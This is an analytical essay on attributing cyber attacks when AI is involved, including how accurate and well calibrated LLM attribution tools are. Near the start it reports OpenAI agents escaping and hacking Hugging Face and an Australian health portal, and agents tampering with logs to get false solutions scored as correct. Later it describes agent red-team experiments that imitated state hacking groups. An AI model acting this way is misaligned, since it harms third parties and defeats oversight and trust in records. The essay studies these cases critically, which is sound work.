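SANS ISC's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises readers to treat OpenAI's admission that its model escaped and hacked a partner as marketing until someone corroborates it, because the admission also advertises the model's abilities. Hugging Face's evidence is good corroboration of who did it, because the company had collected it before OpenAI came forward and the details matched. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, also said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, but Hugging Face's logs are much weaker evidence of intent than of who did it.

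The full story depends more heavily on records that OpenAI controls. OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the agents' behaviour, but Fortune (2026) reports that it limited them to events between July 7 and July 13. CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) reports that researchers later found that OpenAI agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and looked for weaknesses in the site as early as May. OpenAI had already disclosed in August that its agents used six exposed Hugging Face credentials on May 26, but described this as unrelated to the July breach. Outsiders would need the May records to test that judgement.

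An agent may also interfere with the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents attempted to tamper with logs while trying to get false solutions accepted by the program that scored their test. They weren't trying to frame anyone or hide from the police, but an investigator who relies on an AI company's logs should ask whether the agent under investigation could have changed them.

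Hugging Face knew it had an intruder and had an explanation within days. The Australian government learned only in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". If Australian analysts had found the traces in July, they would have seen an unexplained foreign intrusion into a government health system, and a hostile state would have been an obvious suspect.

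Investigators therefore need to consider whether someone's AI agent caused the harm by doing something nobody asked it to do. It is hard to say how likely this explanation is before seeing any evidence, because the known cases come largely from companies that looked for them and chose to disclose them, and so don't provide a base rate. Asking the large AI companies early whether they recognise any of the servers, accounts or credentials takes little effort, and it would have shortened the search in the Hugging Face case. It works only if the company keeps good logs and answers honestly.

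### Have hacking habits stopped identifying anyone?

An investigator who can't find the operator might still recognise the operator's methods. Balassone and colleagues, who gave AI agents the public profiles of five state-linked hacking groups, argue that recognising methods is no longer reliable. Their experiments weaken one kind of evidence, but they fall well short of showing what the study's subtitle calls *the Collapse of TTP-Based Attribution*.

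All the attacking agents used the same model, Claude Opus 4.6. Their instructions drew on the MITRE catalogue of hacking techniques and told them to imitate one of three Russian groups, a Chinese group or a North Korean one. Each imitation ran four times, across two practice networks and two AI defenders, for a total of 20 experiments. The defender had 30 minutes to prepare before each attack. All ten attacks on a simulated company network succeeded, while all ten on a simulated military network failed, mainly because that network was divided into segments and the agents couldn't move between them.

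The researchers then listed the techniques the agents had used in the successful attacks and counted how many appeared in the public profile of the group they were imitating.

| Group imitated | Techniques observed | Found in that group's profile | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT29 (Russia) | 41 | 33 | 80% |
| APT28 (Russia) | 45 | 32 | 71% |
| APT41 (China) | 42 | 27 | 64% |
| APT44, also called Sandworm (Russia) | 42 | 25 | 60% |
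| Lazarus (North Korea) | 38 | 21 | 55% |

The model that carried out the attacks also drafted the lists of techniques from the logs, and a human supervisor corrected them. Nobody asked an analyst to attribute the attacks. A fair test would have given analysts the unlabeled evidence, mixed in some real intrusions by the same groups, and counted how often they named the wrong culprit.

The percentages also compare each imitation only with the group it imitates. If 71% of the techniques in an attack fit APT28 but 65% also fit APT29, an analyst has learned almost nothing about which group was responsible. Such overlap is likely because the groups' profiles share many techniques. The study's own tables list trying common passwords on many accounts, running commands through PowerShell (a standard Windows tool) and searching files for passwords as matches for APT28, APT29 and APT41.

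Even the techniques that Balassone and colleagues consider specific to one imitation appear in others. They single out the reuse of stolen password hashes (scrambled passwords that some Windows systems accept in place of the real ones) for APT28, but their tables also record it for APT29 and APT41. They single out a method of copying passwords from a central Windows server for APT29, but an agent imitating Sandworm used it too. No agent was run without a profile, so it is hard to tell how much of the match came from imitation and how much from the usual steps of breaking into a Windows network.

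The paper gives two different accounts of what went wrong for attribution. According to its abstract, the imitations could plausibly pass for the real groups, which would lead analysts to the wrong culprit. According to its discussion, an analyst couldn't tell the groups apart because the agents' behaviour was "too generic", which would leave analysts without a culprit. The experiments better support the second account, since all 20 attacks began with the same scanning and password guessing.

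Analysts would also have noticed that the agents used no custom malware or encrypted channels to their operators and made no serious attempts to erase their tracks, although the real groups are known for some of these techniques. In eight of the ten successful attacks, the agents took over the defenders' own monitoring software and used it to control the network, which isn't in any of the five profiles. Defenders who saw this repeatedly might learn to recognise a particular AI agent, though not the person running it. But all of these results came from one model and one set of agent software, and a different combination might behave differently.

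Several of the researchers, including the corresponding author, work at Alias Robotics. The company makes the software that ran the agents and one of the two defending models, which it supplies to governments. Another researcher works at CYBER RANGES, which provided the practice networks. The researchers declared no competing interests. A company that sells AI agents for security work benefits if customers believe that such agents can pass for state hackers. The inference from the counts to a "collapse" therefore deserves close scrutiny, though this interest is no reason to doubt the counts themselves.

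The counts support treating a match with a group's published habits as weak evidence, like the copied signature in the earlier example. But the experiments didn't test the evidence that attributions depend on most, such as servers that connect several victims, unpublished code, operators' mistakes and intercepted messages.

### Traces that AI adds

AI agents can be noisy. In the experiments, defenders usually noticed them because they scanned the network or guessed passwords on a huge scale, with more than 50,000 attempts in some runs. In three runs, though, the defender never noticed the attacker. A careful human intruder would avoid making this much noise. Noise helps a victim discover an intrusion and collect more evidence of it, but it doesn't reveal who is responsible.

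Malicious programs that use a language model can leave more specific traces. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described LameHug, a program that sent requests to a model hosted on Hugging Face's platform and then ran the commands it received. The requests were stored in the program, so analysts could read in plain English what the attackers wanted. Such a program also needs an access key to use a hosted model, and the key may lead to an account. Ordinary malware rarely contains a written description of its purpose or a key that somebody had to register for. The Ukrainian team linked LameHug to APT28 with moderate confidence.

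An AI company's record of its customers' requests is the richest new source of evidence. It can contain the attacker's exact instructions, the order of the operation's steps, the names of victims who haven't noticed the intrusion, and payment details.

#### Anthropic and the Chinese state

In November 2025, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, announced it had stopped a spying campaign in which hackers used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimated the AI had done 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for only a handful of decisions in each operation. It judged with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible.

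Critics objected that outsiders could check little of Anthropic's report. It contained no server addresses, file fingerprints or other technical details that defenders could search for in their own networks. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont was among those who complained. Anthropic also did not explain why it blamed the Chinese state. Others thought the announcement served the company's interests because it made Claude look formidable and supported Anthropic's case for regulating AI.

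The account records are strong evidence of what the users asked Claude to do, but much weaker evidence of who they worked for. Anthropic could see the requests, and few outsiders would be better placed to describe them. It even reported that Claude had sometimes invented credentials or presented public information as a secret discovery, which made its product look worse. But the requests alone don't identify a government, so Anthropic must have relied on something more to link the accounts to the Chinese state, perhaps connection records, overlaps with a known group, the choice of victims or information from an intelligence agency. Each of these would deserve a different amount of trust, and readers can't tell which Anthropic used.

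Anthropic may have had good reasons for not publishing more. Publishing its methods would have helped the next attacker avoid them, and details about victims were not its to reveal. But CERT Polska faced similar constraints and published enough about the hacked routers for others to dispute its conclusion. Without comparable details from Anthropic, other companies can't check whether the activity it saw overlaps with a cluster they already track, and they can learn little from its "high confidence" except how sure Anthropic was.

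#### Stolen accounts

An account name can also implicate the wrong person. Criminals steal access to AI models so that someone else pays, which the security company Sysdig named "LLMjacking" in 2024. In early 2025 Microsoft accused a group it calls Storm-2139 of using customers' stolen credentials to generate forbidden content with its AI services. Anyone who looked only at the account names would have blamed the customers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also worked through other people's accounts, including the account of the stranger whose storage they used.

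An AI company has evidence beyond the name on an account. It can see that an account is suddenly being used from a new place, or that one person seems to be using several accounts. But analysts apply the same kind of reasoning to hacked servers, and a careful attacker can defeat it in the same ways.

#### A count of reported cases

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is the broadest public attempt to grade this evidence. By November 17, 2026, it listed 289 reported attacks since January 2023 in which someone had stated or credibly suspected that attackers used AI.

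| Grade | Incidents | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 146 | The AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that attackers used AI, and has evidence such as account records or recovered prompts |
| Strong | 110 | A credible security firm or agency infers the use of AI from traces, such as the style of the code |
| Suspected | 33 | AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or based on an attacker's boast |

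The grades measure how strong the evidence is that attackers used AI, so an attack can be "confirmed" even if nobody knows who carried it out. A "confirmed" grade can also rest on one company's account. Five entries from February 2024 concern state-linked groups that used ChatGPT, and the public evidence for them came mainly from OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. In the whole database, 201 of the 289 incidents have only one independent publisher, and 57 have two or more. The AI model used is unknown in 170 incidents.

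In one database of incidents, AI carried out part of the attack itself in 79 of the 177 recorded for 2026, compared with 13 of 80 in 2025 and none of 27 in 2024. Attackers have probably changed their methods, because better reporting alone is unlikely to explain so steep a rise. But the database probably misses many attackers who run a model on their own hardware, because it counts only published reports.

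### Why skill no longer points to a state

The AI agents at Hugging Face exploited previously unknown flaws and expanded their access around the clock, with no government behind them. Analysts used to treat this level of skill as a sign that a state was responsible, because finding unknown flaws, breaking into many organisations at once and working patiently for weeks took a trained team, and governments were the most likely to pay for one.

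Suppose, using invented rates, that states are responsible for one in five serious intrusions, and that attackers use a previously unknown flaw in 90% of state intrusions but only 5% of the others. By Bayes' rule, evidence that an intruder used such a flaw raises the probability that a state was responsible from 20% to 82%. If AI helps other attackers use such flaws in 45% of their intrusions, the same evidence raises the probability only to 33%. Like a signature that other groups copy, the clue loses value because it does less to distinguish states from other attackers.

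Individuals are already doing what once took a team. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and government bodies, and to demand ransoms from them. An entry in an anonymous wiki, *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, summarises a security company's research on a single operator who attacked nine Mexican government targets over about seven weeks with the help of two AI systems. Nobody has linked the operator to a state, but that doesn't prove there was no link. *AI Hacking Incidents* lists two smaller cases from Japan in early 2025, in which teenagers reportedly used AI to write their attack programs, but it rates the AI's role in both as only "suspected".

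Badly written malware has also become weaker evidence against state involvement. A language model apparently wrote the clumsy LazyWiper program used in the Polish attack. If the attribution to a Russian intelligence agency is right, professional spies used that program despite its poor quality.

The cost of an intrusion may partly make up for the lost value of skill as a clue to who ran it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* quotes OpenAI as saying that the models "spent a substantial amount of inference compute", meaning they did an expensive amount of calculation. If an operation would have cost millions of dollars to run, a teenager is a less likely suspect. But large companies and criminal gangs can also afford computing power, and someone with a stolen account doesn't have to pay for it.

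Other clues concern an attacker's access and purpose, which a better model doesn't automatically provide. An attacker who uses a password that only a handful of officials knew, times their hacking to fit a secret military operation, or spends years stealing information with no resale value has probably had help from a spy or a government. So far, AI has changed access and purpose less than it has changed technical ability.

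### A fake video of a real air strike

AI can also produce public evidence of an attack. On June 23, 2025, during a 12-day war, Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. Soon after, a short video posted on X appeared to be security-camera footage of an explosion blowing open the prison gate. Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, shared it, and several news organisations used it.

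Researchers became suspicious when they compared the video with other pictures of the prison. The opening frame closely resembled an old photograph of the gate, taken from the same angle. The bushes in the video were bare, though it was the middle of summer. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, and others concluded that someone had probably used an AI tool to turn the photograph into a video.

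The strike itself was real. Israel acknowledged it, Iran reported many deaths, and genuine pictures showed damage to the prison. Anyone who concluded that the attack was invented because the video was fake would have been wrong. The forgery should have lowered confidence in the video and whoever supplied it, but not in the strike, which other evidence had already established.

In October 2025 the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, traced the forged video to a network of more than 50 fake accounts on X that was encouraging Iranians to overthrow their government. One of the accounts had posted the video while the bombing was still under way. Making it would have taken some time, so the researchers suspected that its makers had known about the strike in advance. They judged that an Israeli government agency, or a contractor working closely with one, most likely ran the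 network. They had no intercepted order or leaked document to prove this, and their case depended heavily on the timing.

Someone with a fast AI tool and an old photograph might have made the fake after the first bombs fell, and such tools have improved since, so the argument from timing will be weaker in the next case. The comparison with the old photograph doesn't depend on how quickly someone can make a fake, but it worked only because the forger had used a picture that others could find. An investigator can similarly test a suspect log by checking it against a record that a forger wouldn't have known about or couldn't have changed.

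## How accurately AI systems name a culprit, and how well they know it

Hugging Face used AI agents to work out what its intruder had done, but not who the intruder was. Other systems also name a hacking group. They can compare a new intrusion with hundreds of old ones in minutes, but an analyst who relies on such a system needs to know how often it is right, and whether its more confident answers are right more often.

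### From a report to a name

An automated system usually starts with a written report or a log. It picks out the techniques the intruder used, compares them with profiles of known groups, and outputs a name or a ranked list, sometimes with a probability. *On Technique Identification and Threat-Actor Attribution using LLMs and Embedding Models* (Guru, Moss and Kochenderfer, 2025) describes a system that does all of this, built using 727 documents about 29 well-documented groups.

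The system splits each document into three-line pieces. An embedding model, which converts text into numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, matches each piece to the technique in MITRE's catalogue with the closest description. Every piece gets a technique, even if it contains only a title and a date. A group's profile is each technique's share of the matches in the documents about that group.

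To score a group for a new document, the system multiplies each technique's share in the document by its share in the group's profile and adds the results. Suppose half the document's pieces match "phishing" and half match "erasing data". If these techniques make up 10% and 30% of group A's profile, A scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.20. Group B, with 20% and 4%, scores 0.12 and ranks below A. The system can also weight each score by how often the group appears in the training documents, which serves as a base rate.

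On documents held back from training, the system ranked the true group 10.7th out of 29 on average when it treated all groups as equally likely. A random order would put it 15th. Adding base rates improved the average to 7.8th, and better descriptions of the techniques improved it to 7.6th. An analyst working down the list from the best version would pass six or seven wrong groups, on average, before reaching the right one. Base rates may help less in practice, because the held-back documents came from the same collection as the training documents. A group with many reports in one set probably had many in the other, but the next intrusion could come from a group that few people have written about.

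A language model can extract the techniques instead. Guru and colleagues gave GPT-4 reports on 140 groups and asked it to list each group's techniques. On average, about 66% of the techniques it listed for a group were missing from MITRE's list, and it left out 41% of those that MITRE had. Fewer than 1% of the techniques it listed don't exist, and some of the extra ones may be real techniques that human analysts left out. But the prompt also named the group each report was about, which investigators wouldn't know in a new case, so GPT-4 could have filled in techniques from memory.

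An analyst can also skip the profiles, paste a description of an intrusion into a prompt, and ask who did it. The model then relies on whatever it learned about hacking groups in training, and the analyst can't inspect that knowledge.

### Whose answers count as correct

Researchers need correct answers to measure accuracy, and they nearly always take them from earlier attributions by people, so "accuracy" means agreement with those attributions. If 90% of the attributions are right and a system agrees with 95% of all the attributions, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 85% to 95%, depending on whether the disagreements are its mistakes or people's. If the system learned people's mistakes from its training data, its true accuracy will be close to 85%.

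Tests often score a system against the same attributions used to build its profiles of hacking groups, so a system can score well by repeating an error. If some attributions to Sandworm rested on circular reasoning about Ukrainian victims, a system trained on them would repeat that reasoning and be marked correct.

Scores also depend on whether researchers accept different names for the same group. Qian (2026), in *From Unreliable to Usable*, gives the example of a model that answers "Winnti Group" when the answer key says "APT41". When Qian counted such aliases as correct, one model's precision (the share of the names it gave that were right) rose from 39% to 57%.

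### How often the name is right

Stanford AIMS Lab's *CTIBench* reports how five language models performed on an early benchmark from 2024. GPT-4 Turbo scored highest, answering 62% of 5,483 items correctly. But that score also covers questions about security knowledge and software flaws, so it doesn't show how often the model named the right group.

Alam, Bhusal and colleagues (2025), in *AthenaBench*, extended that benchmark with newer material, including 100 attribution questions. To write each question, they had GPT-5 turn a published report into a list of facts with the group's name replaced by "they". People then checked the lists for giveaways such as "the Russian GRU hacking group". The version of February 2026 gives these scores, among others:

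| Model | Multiple-choice security knowledge | Naming the group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 31% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 26% |
| Qwen3 14B | 79% | 17% |

The test had only 100 questions, so GPT-5's underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 49%, and its lead over GPT-4o may be due to chance. GPT-5 may also have had a small advantage because it wrote the summaries. Still, every model did far worse at naming groups than at answering questions about security.

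GPT-5's score rose from 39% to 63% when it could search the web, which suggests that much of the test measures knowledge of what has already been published. One question, whose answer is APT41, lists the malicious programs VOLDEMORT, DUSTTRAP and TOUGHPROGRESS. A model that has memorized who used TOUGHPROGRESS, or looks it up, can answer without using any other evidence. Alam and colleagues had reworded the reports to make them harder to find, but rewording leaves distinctive names in place. Looking things up is useful when a known group returns with known tools, but much less so when an intrusion resembles nothing in print.

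The benchmark's instructions are to name "a known threat actor" and to put only a name on the last line. They don't include "unknown" as an option, and the correct answer to every question is a known group, so a model loses no points by always guessing.

GPT-5 did much better in the tests reported in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025). It linked evidence to the right group 89% of the time and attributed campaigns correctly 71% of the time. The researchers built the tests partly by rewriting existing multiple-choice questions as scenarios. Since the same model scored 39% in one test and 89% in another, neither figure means much unless the reader knows what questions were asked.

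GPT-5 was weaker at detecting false flags, scoring 0.68 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if a system finds most of the false flags and raises few false alarms. Seven models built for cybersecurity scored between 0.29 and 0.58. This weakness is serious because a system that usually names the right group from genuine evidence may still name the wrong one when someone has faked the evidence.

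#### A classifier trained on commands

A system that trains on an intruder's actual behaviour can do better. In *Unveiling Cyber Threat Actors*, Böge, Ertan and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on commands that intruders had typed into honeypots, decoy computers that record what intruders do. A security company, PRODAFT, ran the honeypots and had already sorted the commands by intruder. The researchers replaced details such as internet addresses and file locations with placeholders, so that the classifier couldn't memorise them, and added the length of the pause between commands. The classifier picked the right intruder 95% of the time from four candidates, 94% from ten and 89% from 34.

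Four of the 34 intruders had more than 1,000 command sequences each, while one had only 21. The 89% therefore mostly reflects the intruders with the most data, and the classifier did worse on the others. All the commands came from attackers, so the test didn't measure whether the classifier could distinguish them from an ordinary employee's.

The classifier does not identify states either. The three intruders with the most data belonged to two criminal groups, Evil Corp and Wizard Spider, and the affiliation of the rest was unknown. Recognising one of them again is closer to assigning an intrusion to a cluster of activity than to identifying who is behind that cluster. The classifier can also name only intruders already on its list. Böge and colleagues add that it may not recognise Evil Corp if the group switches to different malware.

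All of the language-model scores above come from older models. GPT-5 had the highest score in AthenaBench, but by October 2026 Qian was testing GPT-6.1 Sol, on the easier task of finding names in reports. A current model may well name more groups correctly, but it can't recover evidence that the description leaves out. If two groups use the same tools in the same way, a better model should be less certain than a weaker one about which group is responsible.

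### Measuring calibration

Researchers measure a language model's confidence by asking it for a percentage, repeating the question and counting how often the answer stays the same, or reading the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer. They then compare that confidence with how often the answers were right.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose a system makes 100 attributions:

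| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 30 points |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 10 points |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 points |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.18, where 0 means perfect calibration. The system was overconfident here, but the ECE alone doesn't show this because it counts underconfidence the same way.

A low ECE also doesn't make confidence useful. This system got 58 answers right, so it would have had an ECE of zero if it had given every answer 58% confidence. Researchers therefore often report the Brier score as well, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The system in the table scores 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving every answer 50% confidence.

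### Reading 350 threat reports

*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested whether models could extract facts from 350 published reports on 86 hacking groups. Earlier studies had found precision of up to 89% on sentences and short paragraphs. The 350 reports, by contrast, averaged 3,009 words and often mentioned other groups or older attacks that a model could confuse with the report's subject.

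Finding out which group a report is about is much easier than attribution, but GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 still got the group wrong in 11–13% of cases. When they also had to give the date the campaign began, they got both right in 72–77% of cases.

The researchers also gave the models a group's name and description and asked for facts from memory. The models got the group's country right 70–78% of the time. When asked what type of group it was, such as a criminal gang or a state actor, two of the models got only 2% right. Random guessing would do better, so those two were probably using different labels from the answer key.

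To test consistency, the researchers gave each model the same input ten times, with settings meant to make its answers as repeatable as possible. The scores barely changed, although the researchers concluded that the models were inconsistent. The ranges they calculated for the average score were at most 2 percentage points wide when the models extracted facts from reports and at most 6 points wide when they answered from memory, which is small compared with an error rate of 11–13%. But an average can stay steady while individual answers change, if as many become right as become wrong. The ranges therefore don't show how often the named group changed, which an analyst handling one case would want to know.

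The evidence for overconfidence is also more mixed than the paper suggests. Mezzi and colleagues could measure calibration only for GPT-4o, the one model whose word probabilities they could read. When it named groups, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.16, and 87% of the names were right. Because confidence can't exceed 100%, a model with that accuracy that was overconfident on every answer could have had an ECE of at most 0.13. If both figures describe the same answers, GPT-4o was underconfident on some of them.

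The way the researchers calculated confidence may partly explain this. They multiplied the probabilities of the pieces of text that make up an answer, so a name made of four pieces, each with a probability of 95%, gets a confidence of only 81%. Either way, an analyst couldn't treat the confidence as the chance that the answer is right.

### Confidence that ranks answers but doesn't verify them

Qian tested newer models on the same collection of reports. He used two low-cost models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, and ran some of the tests on GPT-6.1 Sol. The low-cost models found 96–98% of the groups in the answer key, but only 28–34% of the groups they named were in it. GPT-6.1 Sol did about as well as DeepSeek. These figures look far worse than those of Mezzi and colleagues mainly because the scoring was stricter. If a report about Lazarus also mentioned APT28, and the model listed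 both, APT28 counted as an error.

The models rarely made things up. Qian had two other language models examine a sample of 360 extracted items, including groups, software flaws and attack techniques. After adjusting for how he chose the sample, he found that 66% were mentioned in the report only as background, another 20% were relevant but missing from the answer key, and about 1% had no support in the text. Checking that a name appears in the source, a common way to catch invented answers, would therefore miss most of these errors.

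The models' stated confidence was nearly useless as a probability, because more than 97% of the figures were between 80 and 100. On the larger part of the collection, the expected calibration error (ECE) for group names was 0.53 for GLM and 0.65 for DeepSeek. The ECE was about 0.25 for both when Qian asked each question five times and measured confidence as the share of runs that gave the same name.

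Poorly calibrated confidence can still help an analyst decide which answers to trust first. Qian took the 30% of answers with the highest confidence and measured how much more precise they were than the full set. The table gives the gain for group names:

| How he ranked the answers | DeepSeek | GLM |
|---|---|---|
| The model's stated confidence | 4 points | 32 points |
| How often five runs gave the same name | 18 points | 23 points |
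| How often the name appears in the report | 37 points | 34 points |

Counting how often a name appears, which needs no AI, worked best for both models because a report usually mentions its main subject most often. This wouldn't help with raw evidence, which doesn't name the culprit. Even in reports, a high rank doesn't guarantee that a name is correct. When Qian ranked group names by how consistently the model repeated them, 11 of the first 13 were wrong.

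Qian also added a false sentence to each of 45 reports, attributing the attack to another organisation. DeepSeek accepted the false culprit in 73% of cases and GLM in 96%. A model asked to extract what a report says could fairly repeat a false statement in it, so this isn't quite a test of gullibility. But in Qian's tests with false sentences, the models were about as confident in the false items as in the true ones, and repeated them just as consistently. If a report names the wrong country, asking the model again will probably give the same wrong answer. Qian didn't run this test on GPT-6.1 Sol.

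### Guessing who wrote a text

A study run in July 2026 on a different kind of attribution gives some evidence on stronger models. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three short answers to an exam question about happiness and asked them to match each answer to its author: a 17-year-old man, a 28-year-old woman or a 45-year-old man. The youngest had written the most formal answer.

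| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Correlation between confidence and being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.02 |

Random guessing would be correct 33% of the time. The correlation, which also draws on runs with slightly different prompts, would be 1 if confidence tracked correctness perfectly and 0 if the two were unrelated. Only Claude Fable 5 was reliably more confident when it was right, and the difference was small. Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. A model's average confidence didn't show how far to trust it either, since the most accurate model had one of the lowest averages and the least accurate had the highest.

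Good calibration on average isn't enough. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was 64% and its accuracy was 63%, but its confidence didn't indicate which answers were right. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 27 percentage points, so not all language models are overconfident.

Some of Lee's other results bear on how analysts might question a model. With the three authors to choose from, Claude Fable 5 matched the teenager's text correctly in 33 of 36 attempts. Without the list, it estimated his age to within about three years only 26% of the time. A short list of suspects can likewise make a system look more skilled than it is. When Lee told the same model that the texts came from "a community-college biology final", its accuracy on all three fell from 94% to 69%. Background about a suspect country or a recent threat might also sway an attribution, though Lee didn't test that.

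After each run, Lee revealed the true authors and asked the model to explain its choices. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations, far more than any other model, although it had been the least accurate and most confident. An attribution system that gives thoughtful reasons for its answers may be no better at finding the culprit than one that doesn't.

Lee used only three texts, chosen because their authors' ages didn't fit the stereotype, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence about attribution in general. Repeating the test a thousand times shows only how the models handle those three texts. Lee also didn't compare the models' guesses with human ones. Still, the results show that an analyst shouldn't assume confidence tracks accuracy in a new task, even with a strong model.

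### Why models get it wrong

Meng and colleagues sorted the failures in their tests into three causes. Contradictory sources affected 36% of all test cases for general-purpose models. An old report may blame one group and a newer report another, or two companies may use different names for the same malicious program, as with PlugX and Korplug. Poor generalisation affected 34%, mostly because the attack was new or unlike the cases in the model's training data. Spurious correlations affected 20%. For example, a model might treat Mimikatz, a password-stealing tool that anyone can download, as a sign of a particular group. Cases often had more than one cause.

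For models built for cybersecurity, the shares were 26%, 31% and 12%. These models fell back on memorised patterns in 18% of cases, compared with 3% for general-purpose models. This is especially dangerous in attribution because a group that changes its methods no longer fits the pattern.

The categories are plausible, but the percentages deserve caution. Language models did most of the sorting, and people checked only the cases where the models disagreed or changed their answers. The sorting models included GPT-5 and others that the researchers were also testing. Putting failures into categories afterward also can't prove what caused them. A stronger test would be to remove the contradictory report or the common tool from the evidence and check whether the answer changed.

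Lee summarises work by Xie and colleagues, who say models sound certain when they are wrong because of a stage of training in which developers reward them for good answers. In their account, a model that learns by imitating examples tends to be about as confident as it is accurate, and rewards then make it overconfident. For example, if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "unknown" earns nothing, a model does best by always guessing, even when it is only 10% sure.

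Benchmarks that count only right answers create the same incentive for developers. If AthenaBench subtracted a point for each wrong name, GPT-5's 39 right and 61 wrong answers would give it a score of −22, or +26 with web search. Answering "unknown" every time would score zero. But a government might consider a false accusation at least three times as bad as a correct one is good. If the benchmark subtracted three points for each wrong name, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure, and GPT-5 with web search would score −48.

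Rewards can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-4o's calibration also got worse when Mezzi and colleagues trained it to imitate correct answers. By that account, this training should have kept its confidence matched to its accuracy.

### What helps

Web search produced the largest gain in naming groups, raising GPT-5's score by 24 points. It probably helps least with new attacks, and it can lead several systems to the same mistaken report.

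Giving models examples or extra training often made their answers worse. Mezzi and colleagues found that adding worked examples to the prompt lowered accuracy on group names from 87–89% to 82–84%. Fine-tuning, or further training on correct answers, lowered it to 68–80%. GPT-4o's calibration error (ECE) for group names rose from 0.16 to 0.17 with examples and to 0.25 with fine-tuning. But fine-tuning did help Gemini identify how attackers had got in, raising its F1 score from 0.71 to 0.87. An agency can't assume that training which improves one part of an investigation will improve the rest.

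More specific fixes worked better. Qian's models tended to list every group in a report, so he instructed them to name only the main one. This raised their F1 scores for group names by 0.11 and 0.17. Letting a model retrieve relevant information and reason step by step raised the score by up to 0.13. Neither fix helped with software flaws.

Asking a model to check its own answers helped with GLM but not with DeepSeek. DeepSeek approved 93% of the correct items and 93% of the items that the report mentioned but the answer key didn't include, so its approval didn't help tell them apart. GLM approved 87% and 50% respectively. Its approval therefore multiplies the odds that an item is correct by about 1.7, which is weak but useful evidence. An agency would have to test each model's checking before relying on it.

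A well-chosen instruction can help a model that already has some ability. When Lee reminded the models that writers adapt their style to their audience, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 63% to 84%. Grok 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 showed no clear improvement. Asking the weaker models for a probability for each author, instead of one choice, didn't make them more accurate either.

Developers also seem able to reduce overconfidence. In Lee's test, GPT-4o's average confidence was 60 points above its accuracy, while the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model about two years newer, was 1 point. GPT-4o never refused to answer, but GPT-5.6 Sol refused in 15 runs, sometimes explaining that nobody can reliably infer age or gender from an anonymous text. However, the much newer DeepSeek V4 was as overconfident as GPT-4o, so progress at one company is weak evidence about another's models.

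An agency can also correct a model's confidence after it answers. If answers given with 90% confidence have been right only 60% of the time, the agency can treat "90%" as 60%. But the correction may not carry over to different material. When Qian moved to 30 newer reports, ranking the answers by confidence still helped, but he had to reset the cut-off points.

Checking calibration also requires many cases with known answers, which are rare in attribution. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to each of 20 attributions and 16 prove correct. A perfectly calibrated model would get 16 or fewer right about 13% of the time, so this result is only weak evidence of overconfidence.

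## How an uncertain finding becomes a confident official judgement

A minister who accuses another country has probably never seen the output of an attribution system. The minister has read a summary of an agency's assessment, which drew partly on an analyst's note. The analyst may have been the last person in this chain who knew how the system reached its answer. A weak finding can become a firm accusation without anybody lying if each writer leaves out one qualification that seemed minor.

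### One finding in four documents

In the hypothetical outage, an AI system compares the hidden program with the tools of eight known hacking groups. Its answer then passes through three more documents.

| Document | Wording | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| System's output | "Best match of eight groups: group A, 80%" | Nothing yet |
| Analyst's note | "Technical comparison puts group A at 80%" | The list had only eight groups, and a machine did the comparing |
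| Agency's assessment | "Group A, which works for country B, very likely carried out the attack" | The number, and any doubt about A's employer |
| Minister's statement | "Country B attacked our power grid" | "Very likely", and the chance that A acted without orders |

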